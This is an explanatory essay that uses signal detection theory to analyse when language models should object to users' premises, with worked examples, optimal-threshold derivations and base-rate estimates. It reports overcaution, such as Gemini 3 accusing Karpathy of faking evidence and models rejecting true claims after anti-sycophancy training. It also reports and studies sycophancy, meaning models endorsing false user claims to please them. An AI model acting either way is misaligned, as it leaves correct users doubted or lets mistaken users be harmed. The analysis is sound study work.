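# How skeptical a language model should be of what users tell it, and how training data and base rates set the level

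## Two ways to misjudge a user's claim, and how to measure them

Developers first train conversational language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to predict text, using a very large body of writing. They then fine-tune the models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples so that they reply usefully. A user's message often states or assumes something about the world, called a *premise*, and asks for help that depends on it. The premise can be true or false. A reply that contradicts or corrects it is an *objection*.

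A model can misjudge a user's claim by accepting it when it is false or objecting to it when it is true. The first error leaves the user with a mistake, which the model often builds on, and the second leaves a user who was right in doubt. Making a model more likely to object reduces the first error but increases the second. Researchers have mostly counted the first, usually as *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its users too much or to flatter them.

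### The two errors

On 3 January 2026 US forces attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) recounts in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) that ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and denied both the invasion and the capture. The AI search service Perplexity replied that credible reporting did not support the question's premise, and that any "sensational claims" the user had seen probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Wired's executive editor found that Claude and Google's model handled the news correctly.

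Wired attributed the denial to ChatGPT's training data, which ended in September 2024 in the version it used. CJR was not satisfied with this explanation. Its colleagues at Columbia University's Tow Center entered the same question on 5 January and got the right answer, because this time ChatGPT searched the web. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the difference was probably whether ChatGPT ran a search. Perplexity told Wired that its own system failed because it had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and spent less computation on it.

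The researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025 (the date given in Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'*, 2025). The model's training data ended in 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, and it would not accept that the year was 2025. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* reproduces Karpathy's account of showing it articles and pictures as proof. The model called them fakes, accused him of producing them with generative AI, and listed the "dead giveaways" in genuine Wikipedia entries. Karpathy then noticed that the search tool was off. With search on, the model found the date and accepted it. He suspected that the test version also had an out-of-date system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation), so the episode may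 not be typical of the released product.

Alice Blair describes a related error in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*. Blair asked Gemini 3 to edit a factual newsletter about recent events. In its visible reasoning, the model treated the text as fiction set in 2025, but its edits gave no sign of this. Because an objection has to appear in the reply, this case does not count as one.

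Suppose a home baker writes, "My dough isn't rising. Baking soda feeds the yeast, so how much should I add?" Yeast ferments sugars, and baking soda contains none. A model that answers "half a teaspoon" has missed the false premise, and the baker leaves satisfied but no better off. If the baker had written "sugar" instead of "baking soda", the premise would be true, a quantity would be a good answer, and objecting would be the error. Pairing each version of the message with each kind of reply gives four outcomes.

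| | False premise ("baking soda feeds the yeast") | True premise ("sugar feeds the yeast") |
|---|---|---|
| **The model objects** | Hit | False objection |
| **The model does not object** | Miss | Correct acceptance |

How often each column comes up depends on who is asking and about what. The share of premises that are false in a set of messages is the *base rate*, written π. It can be very different in a benchmark, the examples used in fine-tuning and a month of real use.

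A miss is called *factual sycophancy* when the model endorses a user's false claim that it would otherwise recognize as false. A model that has never learned what yeast ferments may instead agree with the baker out of ignorance. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) therefore builds its examples of sycophancy only from facts that the model judges correctly. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) applies a similar filter with a neutral prompt. Agreeing with a user that 18 − 12 = 5 can show sycophancy only if the model answers 6 when nobody has suggested an answer.

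Training or prompting a model against sycophancy can cause the opposite fault, *over-correction*, in which the model rejects true claims or valid corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) measured this by taking 1,000 questions that models had at first answered wrongly and adding a tentative hint from the user that contained the right answer. Models fine-tuned on an anti-sycophancy dataset accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these hints.

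### Evidence and a threshold

Signal detection theory can describe this sort of decision. Psychologists and engineers developed it in the mid-twentieth century for observers who must report a faint signal against a noisy background, such as a radar operator deciding whether a blip is an aircraft. Here the signal is a false premise, and the model's objection corresponds to the operator's "yes".

The theory assumes that each message gives the model some amount of evidence that the premise is false, which can be pictured as a position on a line. "Evidence" means anything in the model's processing that pushes it toward an objection, such as stored facts, search results or an odd turn of phrase. The amounts form a bell curve over many false premises and a second bell curve, further to the left, over many true ones. The curves overlap because some true premises look doubtful (a head of state captured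 overnight) and some false ones look ordinary.

In real models the overlap can be large. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) asked models directly whether questions posted on Reddit were sound. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the sound questions an average score of 0.93 and the ones with a false premise 0.84. The sound questions scored higher, as they should, but the difference was small, and the model rated most of the faulty questions as sound too.

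Next comes a threshold. The model objects when the evidence lies to the right of it and goes along with the premise otherwise. This fixes two rates:

- the *hit rate*, H, is the share of false premises to which the model objects, so that 1 − H is the share it misses;
- the *false-objection rate*, F, is the share of true premises to which it wrongly objects.

The hit rate and the false-objection rate both rise as the threshold moves left and fall as it moves right. If the curves stay where they are, moving the threshold can't increase hits and reduce false objections at the same time.

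Recovering the picture from the two rates takes one piece of machinery. The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from its center: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. Put the center of the true-premise curve at 0 and give both curves a standard deviation of 1. Call the center of the false-premise curve d′ and the position of the threshold t. The share of true premises to the right of the threshold is F, which means t = −z(F). The share of false premises to the right of it is H, which means t − d′ = −z(H). Subtract the second equation from the first, and the *sensitivity* comes out:

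d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves. It describes how well the model separates false premises from true ones, wherever the threshold sits, and a d′ of 0 means that it cannot separate them at all. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, t − d′/2, which works out as:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The higher c is, the more evidence of falsity a model needs before it objects, so a trusting model has a high c and a skeptical one has a low or negative c. At c = 0, the model misses false premises at the same rate as it objects to true ones.

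Plotting H against F at every threshold, with d′ held fixed, gives the *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC curve. Its equation is H = Φ(z(F) + d′), where Φ is the inverse of z. At a d′ of 1.53, a model with a false objection rate of 1% catches 21% of false premises. At 10% false objections it catches 60%, at 22% it catches 78%, and at 40% it catches 90%. The model's ability to tell true premises from false ones is the same at all four thresholds. A better discriminator has a curve that bows further toward the corner where H is 1 and F is 0.

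These methods also apply to decisions other than whether to object to a premise. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, use the same formulas and curve to study whether a model refuses a request, with unsafe requests as the signal. They also address the problem that z is infinite when a model objects to every item of one kind, or to none. The usual fix, the log-linear correction, adds half an objection to the count and one item to the total, so 100 objections out of 100 become 100.5 out of 101.

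The bell curves are an assumption about behavior, and nobody has found them inside a model. Their equal spread is also an assumption, which studies of language models do not always test. The method also sorts replies into two categories, although some replies hedge. This limitation may matter less than it seems. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, studied how seven models respond when a user disputes an answer. They scored the replies twice, counting partial agreement first as holding firm and then as giving way. The choice changed d′ by at most 0.09 and c by at most 0.12.

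### Equal accuracy, opposite habits

Suppose we test two models, each on 100 false premises and 100 true ones. The skeptical model objects to 90 of the false premises and 40 of the true ones, while the trusting model objects to 60 of the false premises and 10 of the true ones.

| | Skeptical model | Trusting model |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| False-objection rate, F | 0.40 | 0.10 |
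| Misses + false objections | 10 + 40 | 40 + 10 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| z(H) | 1.28 | 0.25 |
| z(F) | −0.25 | −1.28 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Criterion, c | −0.51 | +0.51 |

Each model makes 50 errors in 200 messages, so a leaderboard would show a tie. Their sensitivity is also identical, since both sit on the ROC curve described above, though at different points. They differ in their criterion, which has the same size but opposite signs. Users would notice the difference at once, because one model contradicts four in ten correct people and the other contradicts one in ten.

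The two models also tie only when π is one half, because accuracy is πH + (1 − π)(1 − F). H and F are calculated without π, since each is a share within one column of the table of outcomes. This is a good reason to report both instead of a single accuracy.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar pair of real models, tested on a benchmark of when to call an external tool. The two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. A developer who saw only the accuracies would have no reason to treat the models differently, although Gemma needs to call the tool more often and Phi less often.

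Dong and colleagues warn that c depends on the test items, because it measures the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two curves, and the items determine the curves. If subtle falsehoods replace blatant ones, the false-premise curve moves toward the true-premise curve. The midpoint moves with it, so c rises even though the model's threshold hasn't changed. A c of +0.5 on one benchmark and +0.2 on another is therefore weak evidence that the model behaved more skeptically on the second. Comparisons of c are safe between models, or between versions of one model, tested on the same items.

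### What the criterion is not

People call a model gullible or stubborn on the strength of several different measurements, and it helps to keep them apart.

Sensitivity is the quantity most easily confused with the criterion, because a shift in either changes the number of errors. For example, turning on Karpathy's search tool gave the model evidence about the date that it had lacked, which is most naturally seen as a gain in sensitivity for claims of that kind. An instruction to trust the user about dates would also have ended the argument, but by moving the criterion instead, and the model would have just as readily believed a user who claimed that the year was 2035.

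Calibration is a separate property. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims to which it gives an 80% chance of being true are true. Suppose a model puts the chance of falsity at 20% for every true premise and at 30% for every false one. It is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 25% would separate true premises from false ones without error. With a threshold of 50%, it would never object to anything. A model that answers "10%" for every premise in a set where one in ten is false is perfectly calibrated, but its answers are useless for deciding when to object. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) makes the general point that a model's confidence can discriminate well between its right and wrong answers while being poorly calibrated, or the reverse. The standard calibration scores do not help much in telling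 these two properties apart. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, objects that they combine how much a model knows with how well its confidence tracks that knowledge.

A model can also rate a claim as doubtful and still act on it. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models false notices, such as demands for payment, and had them rate the credibility of each on a seven-point scale. A user then asked the model to act on the notice with simulated tools. Depending on the model, it carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases where it had rated the notice 3 or lower. The criterion that matters to a user is the one the model applies when it replies or acts, and credibility ratings may not reveal it.

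Many tests give the model a premise and ask for a yes or a no, so a model that simply favors "no" will look skeptical. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a bias toward "no" on questions in English, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement, but no clear pattern in German or Polish. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly to "yes" and others to "no". It measures accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", and uses the lower of the two as the model's score, so a model that always gives the same answer gets zero.

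Asking each question twice, with the meaning of the answers reversed, separates a model's leaning toward a word from its threshold. Dong and colleagues asked whether using a certain tool was a wise choice, and then whether it was a mistake. Reluctance to approve of using the tool shows up under both wordings, but a preference for the word "no" makes the model look more reluctant under the first and less reluctant under the second. The average of the two measured thresholds is then the real threshold, and half their difference is the preference for the word. In four of the 16 models tested this way, that preference accounted for nearly all of the apparent reluctance. The other 12 were still reluctant after correcting for it. The same check works for premises, with "Is this right?" and "Is this mistaken?" as the two questions.

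### Why a test needs true premises too

Many tests of how models handle false premises include only false premises. In one example, *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), the GPT model rejected 84.08% of the false presuppositions, the Llama model 50.05% and the Mistral model 2.44%, and the paper treats 100% as the ideal. These figures are hit rates, but calculating d′ or c also requires F, the rate at which a model rejects true premises, which can't be measured without true premises in the test.

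The published hit rate alone doesn't show how well a model tells true premises from false ones. If the GPT model objects to 2% of true premises, its hit rate of 84.08% gives a d′ of about 3.05, which is very good discrimination. If it also objects to 84.08% of true premises, d′ is 0 and its objections carry no information. A program that began every reply with "That's not right" would reach the ideal score, beating a careful model that catches 95% of false premises and wrongly disputes 5% of true ones. Mistral's hit rate of 2.44% does show that the model accepts nearly all false premises, whatever F is, but not whether it fails to notice the falsehoods or has a threshold for objecting that is too high for the evidence to reach.

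Studies of users who dispute an answer have had the same gap. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) observes that earlier studies mostly counted the right answers that models abandoned under challenge, and it adds the rate at which a challenge leads a model to correct a wrong one. Basta and colleagues tested both cases. They collected exam questions that a model answered the same way every time, some rightly and some wrongly, and had a simulated user insist on a different answer. The user's answer was wrong where the model had been right, and right where the model had been wrong. Llama 3.3 70B gave way in 96% to 100% of conversations in both groups, so a test using only users who were right would have shown only that it almost always accepts corrections. Two GPT-6 models gave way to a wrong user in at most 25% of conversations, with a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8.

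(In that study the "yes" is giving way, where here it is objecting. The swap leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c, so a negative c in its results marks a trusting model.)

One-sided scoring does the most harm when people use it to judge a remedy. Kanaan and colleagues paired each of their 196 false notices with a legitimate one and tested a short warning about misinformation. For Gemini-3.6-Flash, the warning cut harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also cut correct actions on the legitimate notices from 89% to 48%. If every failure to act counts as an objection, which is a rough translation, H rises from 0.71 to 0.93 and F from 0.11 to 0.52. Sensitivity falls from about 1.8 to 1.4, and c from +0.34 to −0.76. On these figures, the warning made the model more suspicious of both kinds of notice and no better at telling them apart. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*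 (2026) similarly concludes that remedies for sycophancy should improve selectivity, and that suppression alone can make a model less willing to revise an answer when the user has real evidence.

Adding questions with true premises can change the diagnosis. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on the user's own device with 110 questions that embed a false premise. The model abstained or corrected the premise in 30.9% of cases and made up an answer in the rest. It wrongly refused one of 150 answerable control questions (0.7%). The paper concludes that the model fails to recognize when a question should go unanswered. But the two rates together give a d′ of about 2.0, better than either model in the worked example, and a c of about +1.5, which is extremely trusting. The model may therefore pick up a fair amount of evidence that something is wrong with a question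 but seldom act on it. The estimate is loose because it depends on a single wrongly refused question. With F at 2%, the upper end of the paper's interval, d′ drops to about 1.6 and c to about +1.3.

The result also depends on which true premises go into the test. Ordinary questions with ordinary answers give a model little reason to object, so they keep F low and inflate d′. Matched pairs are harder to pass by accident. In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) built a benchmark of flawed requests for recommendations by having a model write a sound request, then insert one fault while changing as little else as possible. The baker's two messages are a pair of this kind. Such pairs still leave out true premises that sound false, so a test has to add some to catch errors like ChatGPT's denial about Caracas and Gemini's about the year.

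## Where the criterion should sit

The skeptical and trusting models in the worked example tied because half of the premises were false and every error counted the same. Neither condition usually holds outside a test. Signal detection theory gives a formula for the best threshold, given the base rate and how harmful each of the two kinds of error is.

### Deriving the best threshold

Say that a miss costs M, a false objection costs W, and correct replies cost nothing. Having read a message, the model puts some probability p on the premise being false. Accepting the premise then costs pM on average, and objecting costs (1 − p)W. Objecting is cheaper when

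p / (1 − p) > W / M

The left side is the odds that the premise is false. These odds depend on how common false premises are in general and on the evidence in this particular message, and Bayes' rule separates the two:

p / (1 − p) = [π / (1 − π)] × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares the heights of the two bell curves at the point where the evidence falls. If it is 3, evidence of that strength turns up three times as often with false premises as with true ones. Putting the two lines together, the model should object when the likelihood ratio exceeds

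β = [(1 − π) / π] × [W / M]

It remains to turn β into a position on the line. The curves have a standard deviation of 1 and centers at 0 and d′, so their heights at a point x are proportional to exp(−x²/2) and exp(−(x − d′)²/2). Dividing the second by the first and taking the logarithm gives d′(x − d′/2). The likelihood ratio therefore exceeds β when x − d′/2 exceeds ln β / d′. The criterion is already the distance from the midpoint d′/2, so its best value is

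c* = ln β / d′

Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the same rule more generally by giving correct responses values of their own. W is then the difference in value between accepting a true premise and objecting to it, and M is the corresponding difference for a false one. In Landy's derivation, ln β is the sum of a term set by the base rate and a term set by W and M. For an airport baggage screener, both terms are large but have opposite effects. Bombs are very rare, which calls for a high threshold, but missing one is a disaster, which calls for a low threshold.

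### When false premises are rare

The table gives the best criterion at four base rates for a model with a d′ of 1.5, assuming for now that both kinds of error are equally bad. The 13% base rate comes from a small sample of real chatbot questions that Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) labeled by hand in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*.

| Base rate, π | β | Best criterion, c* | Hit rate, H | False-objection rate, F | Errors per 1,000 messages |
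|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 77% | 23% | 227 |
| 25% | 3 | 0.73 | 51% | 7% | 175 |
| 13% | 6.7 | 1.27 | 30% | 2% | 110 |
| 5% | 19 | 1.96 | 11% | 0.3% | 48 |

At a base rate of 13%, this model does best with a criterion of 1.27, which lets 70% of false premises pass. Of 1,000 messages, 130 have a false premise and 870 a true one. With the neutral criterion of 0, the model catches about 100 of the 130 but contradicts 197 users who were right, so two in three of its objections are wrong. At 1.27, it catches about 60 fewer false premises but avoids almost 180 wrong objections.

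The odds for a single message show why. A typical false premise, one at the center of its curve, produces evidence with a likelihood ratio of exp(d′²/2), which is 3.1 here. Before reading the message, the model should think a true premise 6.7 times as likely as a false one. After evidence that favors falsity by 3.1 to 1, the premise is still about twice as likely to be true as false. Only more blatant falsehoods produce enough evidence to make an objection more likely to be right than wrong. This model makes 110 errors, only slightly fewer than the 130 that a model that never objects would make.

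Doubling d′ to 3 raises the likelihood ratio for a typical false premise from 3.1 to 90, so the model can be 93% sure that such a premise is false. The best criterion drops to 0.63. The model then objects to 81% of false premises and still to only 2% of true ones, making 39 errors in 1,000 messages. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) makes the general point that the higher an observer's sensitivity, the more it should rely on what it observes and the less on prior expectations or rewards.

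Intuition is a poor guide to how far the threshold should move. Landy notes that people choose badly when the base rate is far from one half. Locke and Robinson reanalyzed an experiment in which listeners told high tones from low ones and earned four times as much for recognizing a high one. The best criterion was about −0.4, but healthy participants averaged −0.13, which was in the right direction but not far enough. A developer who adjusts a model's skepticism by intuition may well also adjust it too little.

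### When one error costs more

The criterion can move back toward neutral if a miss is worse than a false objection. At a base rate of 13%, β returns to 1, the neutral criterion, when a miss is about 6.7 times as bad as a false objection. The next table keeps π at 13% and d′ at 1.5 and varies only this ratio, M/W. Its second column gives the probability above which the model should object, 1/(1 + M/W).

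| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false objection | Object if the chance of falsity exceeds | c* | H | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.73 | 16% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 50% | 1.27 | 30% | 2% |
| 6.7 | 13% | 0 | 77% | 23% |
| 20 | 5% | −0.73 | 93% | 49% |

One user writes, "Goldfish have a three-second memory, so what should I call mine?" The premise is false, but little depends on it, and a wrong correction would spoil a pleasant exchange, so this message belongs near the top of the table. Another user writes, "Ibuprofen is fine with the warfarin I take, so how much can I have for a headache?" The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, so a miss could put this user in hospital. Objecting to a true premise about a harmless pair of drugs would only lead to an unnecessary call to the pharmacist. A ratio of 20 is not extreme here, but with this d′, acting on it means objecting to half of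 the users who are right.

The two adjustments can also move the criterion in the same direction. Wang and colleagues warn that their estimate may be too low for medicine and law, where laypeople know less. If a quarter of medical premises are false, the best criterion at a ratio of 20 falls from −0.73 to −1.27.

### The argument for a trusting model

With the formula in hand, the case for letting models trust their users has four steps:

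1. Most of the premises in users' messages are true.
2. The model can't separate true premises from false ones perfectly, so a threshold that catches more falsehoods also contradicts more people who are right.
3. Contradicting someone who is right is about as bad as letting a falsehood pass.
4. The model should therefore object only on strong evidence, even though it will miss most falsehoods that are hard to spot.

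Wang and colleagues offer some direct support. They compared plain answering with several methods that check a question's premises first, scored each on questions with true and with false premises, and weighted the scores by the 13% base rate. Plain answering scored highest. The checking methods caught more false premises, but they also rejected true ones, which lowered their scores more than the extra catches raised them.

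The same argument exists for human readers. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, start from estimates that about 5% of the news people see online in the United States and Europe is misinformation. In experiments, people accept about 60% of true news and 30% of fake news. The paper scores an information environment by the share of news that is reliable and accepted, minus the share that is misinformation and accepted. In its simulations, getting people to accept one percentage point more of the reliable news improves the score as much as stopping them from believing any misinformation at all. (The averages alone put the break-even nearer 1.6 points, which hardly changes the lesson.)

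Under this scoring, readers with those acceptance rates score 55.5 out of 100, while a reader who believed everything would score 90, because an accepted falsehood subtracts exactly as much as an accepted truth adds. Anyone who finds believing everything an odd ideal has to explain why the two should not be weighted equally.

Missing a user's false claim can do more harm than objecting to a true one. Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2023), in *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions*, cite health behavior among the areas where misinformation can harm individuals and societies. A few disasters can account for most of the average harm. Suppose 99 misses in 100 are as harmful as a false objection, and the hundredth is a thousand times as harmful. The average miss is then 11 times as harmful as a false objection, and the best single criterion at a 13% base rate becomes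 slightly skeptical, at −0.33. The person harmed may also not be the user. When a parent states a child's dose, a false objection would annoy the parent, but a miss would harm the child. A developer who sets the criterion by user ratings will count the parent's annoyance and overlook the harm to the child.

Acerbi and colleagues admit that their model leaves out extraordinarily damaging items. They reply first that much misinformation that looks dangerous seems to have had minimal effects, and second that every damaging falsehood has a true counterpart, so the benefit of accepting the truth is as large as the cost of accepting the falsehood. The second reply applies well to chatbots. A user might write, "Ibuprofen is dangerous with my warfarin, so what else can I take?" A model that disputes this true claim creates the same risk of bleeding as a model that accepts the false claim that the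 combination is safe. High stakes alone therefore do not justify skepticism, because β depends only on the ratio of the costs.

If a model wrongly doubts a user's claim that two drugs are safe together, the result is an unnecessary phone call, but wrongly accepting the claim can lead to a death. The threshold for doubt should therefore be lower for claims that reassure than for claims that urge care. This applies even within medicine, where a single threshold would be wrong for one of the two kinds of claim.

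Accepting a user's mistaken belief can also spread it. The user may hold it more firmly, repeat it to others and bring it back in the next message. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated 100-round conversations between a chatbot and users who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In each round the user voiced an opinion, and the bot replied with either a randomly chosen fact or the claim that best supported the opinion. Even when the bot gave the supporting claim in only 10% of rounds, significantly more users became 99% sure of something false than when it always chose facts at random. When it gave the supporting claim in every round, half became that sure of something false. Restricting the bot to true statements reduced the effect but did not remove it, because the bot could still choose which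 truths to mention.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to guess the rule behind number triples such as 2-4-6 (the rule was "all even") while a chatbot supplied further examples. When the examples were chosen at random, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9% when GPT-5.1 behaved as it does by default. When the chatbot deliberately supplied counterexamples to the participant's guess, 14.1% found the rule, about half the rate with random examples.

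These results make a miss more harmful, but they do not simply favor a lower threshold. Chandra and colleagues' impartial bot selects facts without regard to what would please the user, and it never explicitly objects. A trusting model could do the same, and a skeptical model could still flatter the user whenever it raises no objection. The counterexamples in Batista and Griffiths's experiment also suggest that contradicting people as a policy is a poor substitute for giving them unbiased information.

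It is less clear whether the feedback would matter across a whole population. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) simulated groups that converged on a wrong belief, with too much confidence, when models repeated users' beliefs back to them. Acerbi and colleagues added feedback to their own model and found that misinformation took over only if accepting it boosted its spread about a hundred times as much as accepting reliable news boosted the spread of reliable news. Their simulated readers begin in an environment that is 95% reliable, whereas Chandra and colleagues' users begin undecided on a single question, which partly explains the difference. Feedback is therefore most worrying in long conversations that keep returning to one doubtful belief, where the model has reason to lower its threshold for doubting the user as the conversation goes on.

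Then there is the question of whose costs count. A nurse, an anxious patient, a company that sells a chatbot and a public health agency would put different numbers on M and W, and no measurement settles which is right. The formula can at least show what a given model's behavior implies. Turning it around gives

M / W = [(1 − π) / π] × exp(−c d′)

At a 13% base rate, the trusting model from the earlier example has the best threshold for someone who thinks a miss is three times as bad as a false objection, and the skeptical model has the best threshold for someone who thinks it is 15 times as bad. These two people could agree on every fact and still want different models. When Wang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash check premises with web search, it rejected 94% of the false ones and 24% of the true ones on a synthetic benchmark. At the same base rate, that threshold would be best if a miss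 were about 17 times as bad as a false objection, though presumably nobody chose that ratio.

One option is to let users set the criterion. In the 1990s Microsoft built LookOut, an assistant that offered to make calendar entries from emails. Its users could enter their own values for each outcome or set the thresholds directly. This works for a calendar, but less well for the parent asking about a dose, who would be choosing on the child's behalf.

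### Replies between accepting and objecting

A model can also ask a question, flag a doubt while answering, or answer conditionally ("if those tablets are warfarin, avoid ibuprofen"). Such a reply takes some of the user's time whether the premise is true or false, but it usually does less harm than either error. With this third option, the model needs two thresholds instead of one.

Suppose a false objection has a loss of 1, a miss has a loss of k, and the intermediate reply has a loss of q and always clears the matter up. If p is the probability that the premise is false, the expected loss is pk for accepting, 1 − p for objecting and q for the intermediate reply. The intermediate reply has the lowest expected loss when p is between q/k and 1 − q. Below that range the model should accept the premise, and above it the model should object.

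When both kinds of error are equally bad and q is 0.2, the band runs from 20% to 80%. For the model with a d′ of 1.5 and a base rate of 13%, misses per 1,000 messages fall from 91 to 44 and false objections from 19 to about 1. The total loss drops from 110 to 85, including the loss from 194 intermediate replies. But 118 of those replies go to people who were right. If q rises to half the loss from an error, the band closes and the intermediate reply is never worth giving. When one kind of error is worse than the other, the band closes when q reaches k/(1 + k).

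Doctors have long used the same scheme. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), a physician withholds treatment if disease is unlikely enough, treats at once if it is likely enough, and orders a test only if the probability falls in between. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes how LookOut used two thresholds to choose between doing nothing, asking and acting. The thresholds can change with the situation. For instance, an unwanted interruption is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on other work, so the system should then require a higher probability before it acts without being asked.

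When stakes are high, this scheme can flag too many true claims. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false objection, and a flagged doubt is 0.2 times as harmful, the lower edge of the band is a 1% chance that the claim is false. The model with a d′ of 1.5 would then flag a doubt to 85% of the users who were right. The calculation counts every flag as equally useful, but users who see one on nearly every answer will stop reading them, so the flags will no longer prevent misses. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) reports a similar problem. A fixed break-even rule determined when the system should defer a ticket instead of routing it. In seven setups with prompted language models, the rule deferred every ticket because the models' confidence was too weak a guide.

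*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the rule to the statistician C.-K. Chow's work in 1957. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) applies it to systems that can send a decision for review. If a wrong action is ten times as bad as a review, the system should act alone only when it is at least 90% sure. The rule also depends on calibration, because an overconfident system can follow it exactly and still act far too often. For this reason, *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) calibrates a system's probabilities before applying thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the stakes.

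People seem to follow a rough version of this rule. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 118 participants how they would respond to requests such as fetching a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Going from one possible cabinet to two raised the rating for asking "which?" by about 20 points out of 100, and adding a third did not raise it further. When a mistake would do more damage, as when the request was to break down a door with a sledgehammer, the rating rose by only about 4 points.

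An intermediate reply lowers the expected loss only if it can change what happens next. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states that a question has no informational value if no possible answer would alter the system's beliefs or actions. Asking the baker "Are you sure that baking soda feeds yeast?" would not help, because the baker is sure and the model would learn nothing new from a yes. A more useful question is "Is there any sugar in the dough?", because the baker knows the answer and the advice depends on it.

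*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the tool-use study, turned the principle into a method. The model generates possible answers to a question, estimates how much each would improve its final choice, and asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. The test mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing an illness, worth 10. With a low penalty per question, the method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best fixed confidence threshold.

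Asking the user is therefore a good way to check premises about their own situation, such as which tablets are in the cupboard. For a premise about the wider world, such as the capture of a president overnight, a web search is much more informative than the user's confirmation. If the model can neither ask nor search, a conditional answer is useful when the answer for each case is short. If the user just wants a name for a goldfish, the model should suggest one without checking the premise.

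## How often users' premises are false, and how often models object

The best criterion depends on how often users' premises are false, which only a handful of studies have tried to measure. Their estimates range from 0% to 26%. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted as false and whose questions they read.

### Estimates of the base rate

Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5) is a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Yu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *CREPE*, labeled 8,466 of its questions and found a false premise in 26%. Their annotators relied on the most upvoted comment under each question, and marked a premise as false if the commenter had said it was false. For example, they marked the question "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" because the commenter had explained that power plants don't store it.

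Xu, Li and Choi (2022), in *How Do We Answer Complex Questions*, studied the same forum and found that the answer rejected a premise in only 10% of cases. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to partial rejections, which only they counted. Some ELI5 questions are borderline. One user asked how insects survive the winter when they have such short lives, and the top commenter replied that some insects live longer. The premise is false only if the user meant all insects.

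Xu and colleagues also examined 100 answers from WebGPT, a dataset in which trained writers searched the web and answered questions from ELI5. None of these answers rejected a premise. Because the questions came from the same forum, some probably contained false premises, which the writers probably didn't correct. Any base rate inferred from answers leaves out the false premises that the answerer missed or let pass.

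People who type questions into Google seem to make fewer false assumptions, although one often-cited figure suggests otherwise. For *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) read 100 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset that pairs Google queries with Wikipedia articles. All 100 began with words like "who" or "where", and the dataset's annotators had found them unanswerable. Thirty rested on a premise that the article did not support, such as that Japanese dwarf flying squirrels are for sale somewhere. Questions beginning with such words make up 69% of the dataset, so the team scaled the 30% down to 21%.

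The 21% that Wang and colleagues cite as a rate for natural questions is a share of only the unanswerable ones. Unanswerable questions make up 51% of Natural Questions, so the rate over the whole dataset is about 11%. Even that is too high for false premises, because a single article may not support a premise that is true. Yu and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5% of the dataset's questions have a false premise by their own definition, probably because its creators filtered the questions heavily. Xu's team found false premises in 2% of questions that need a paragraph-length answer.

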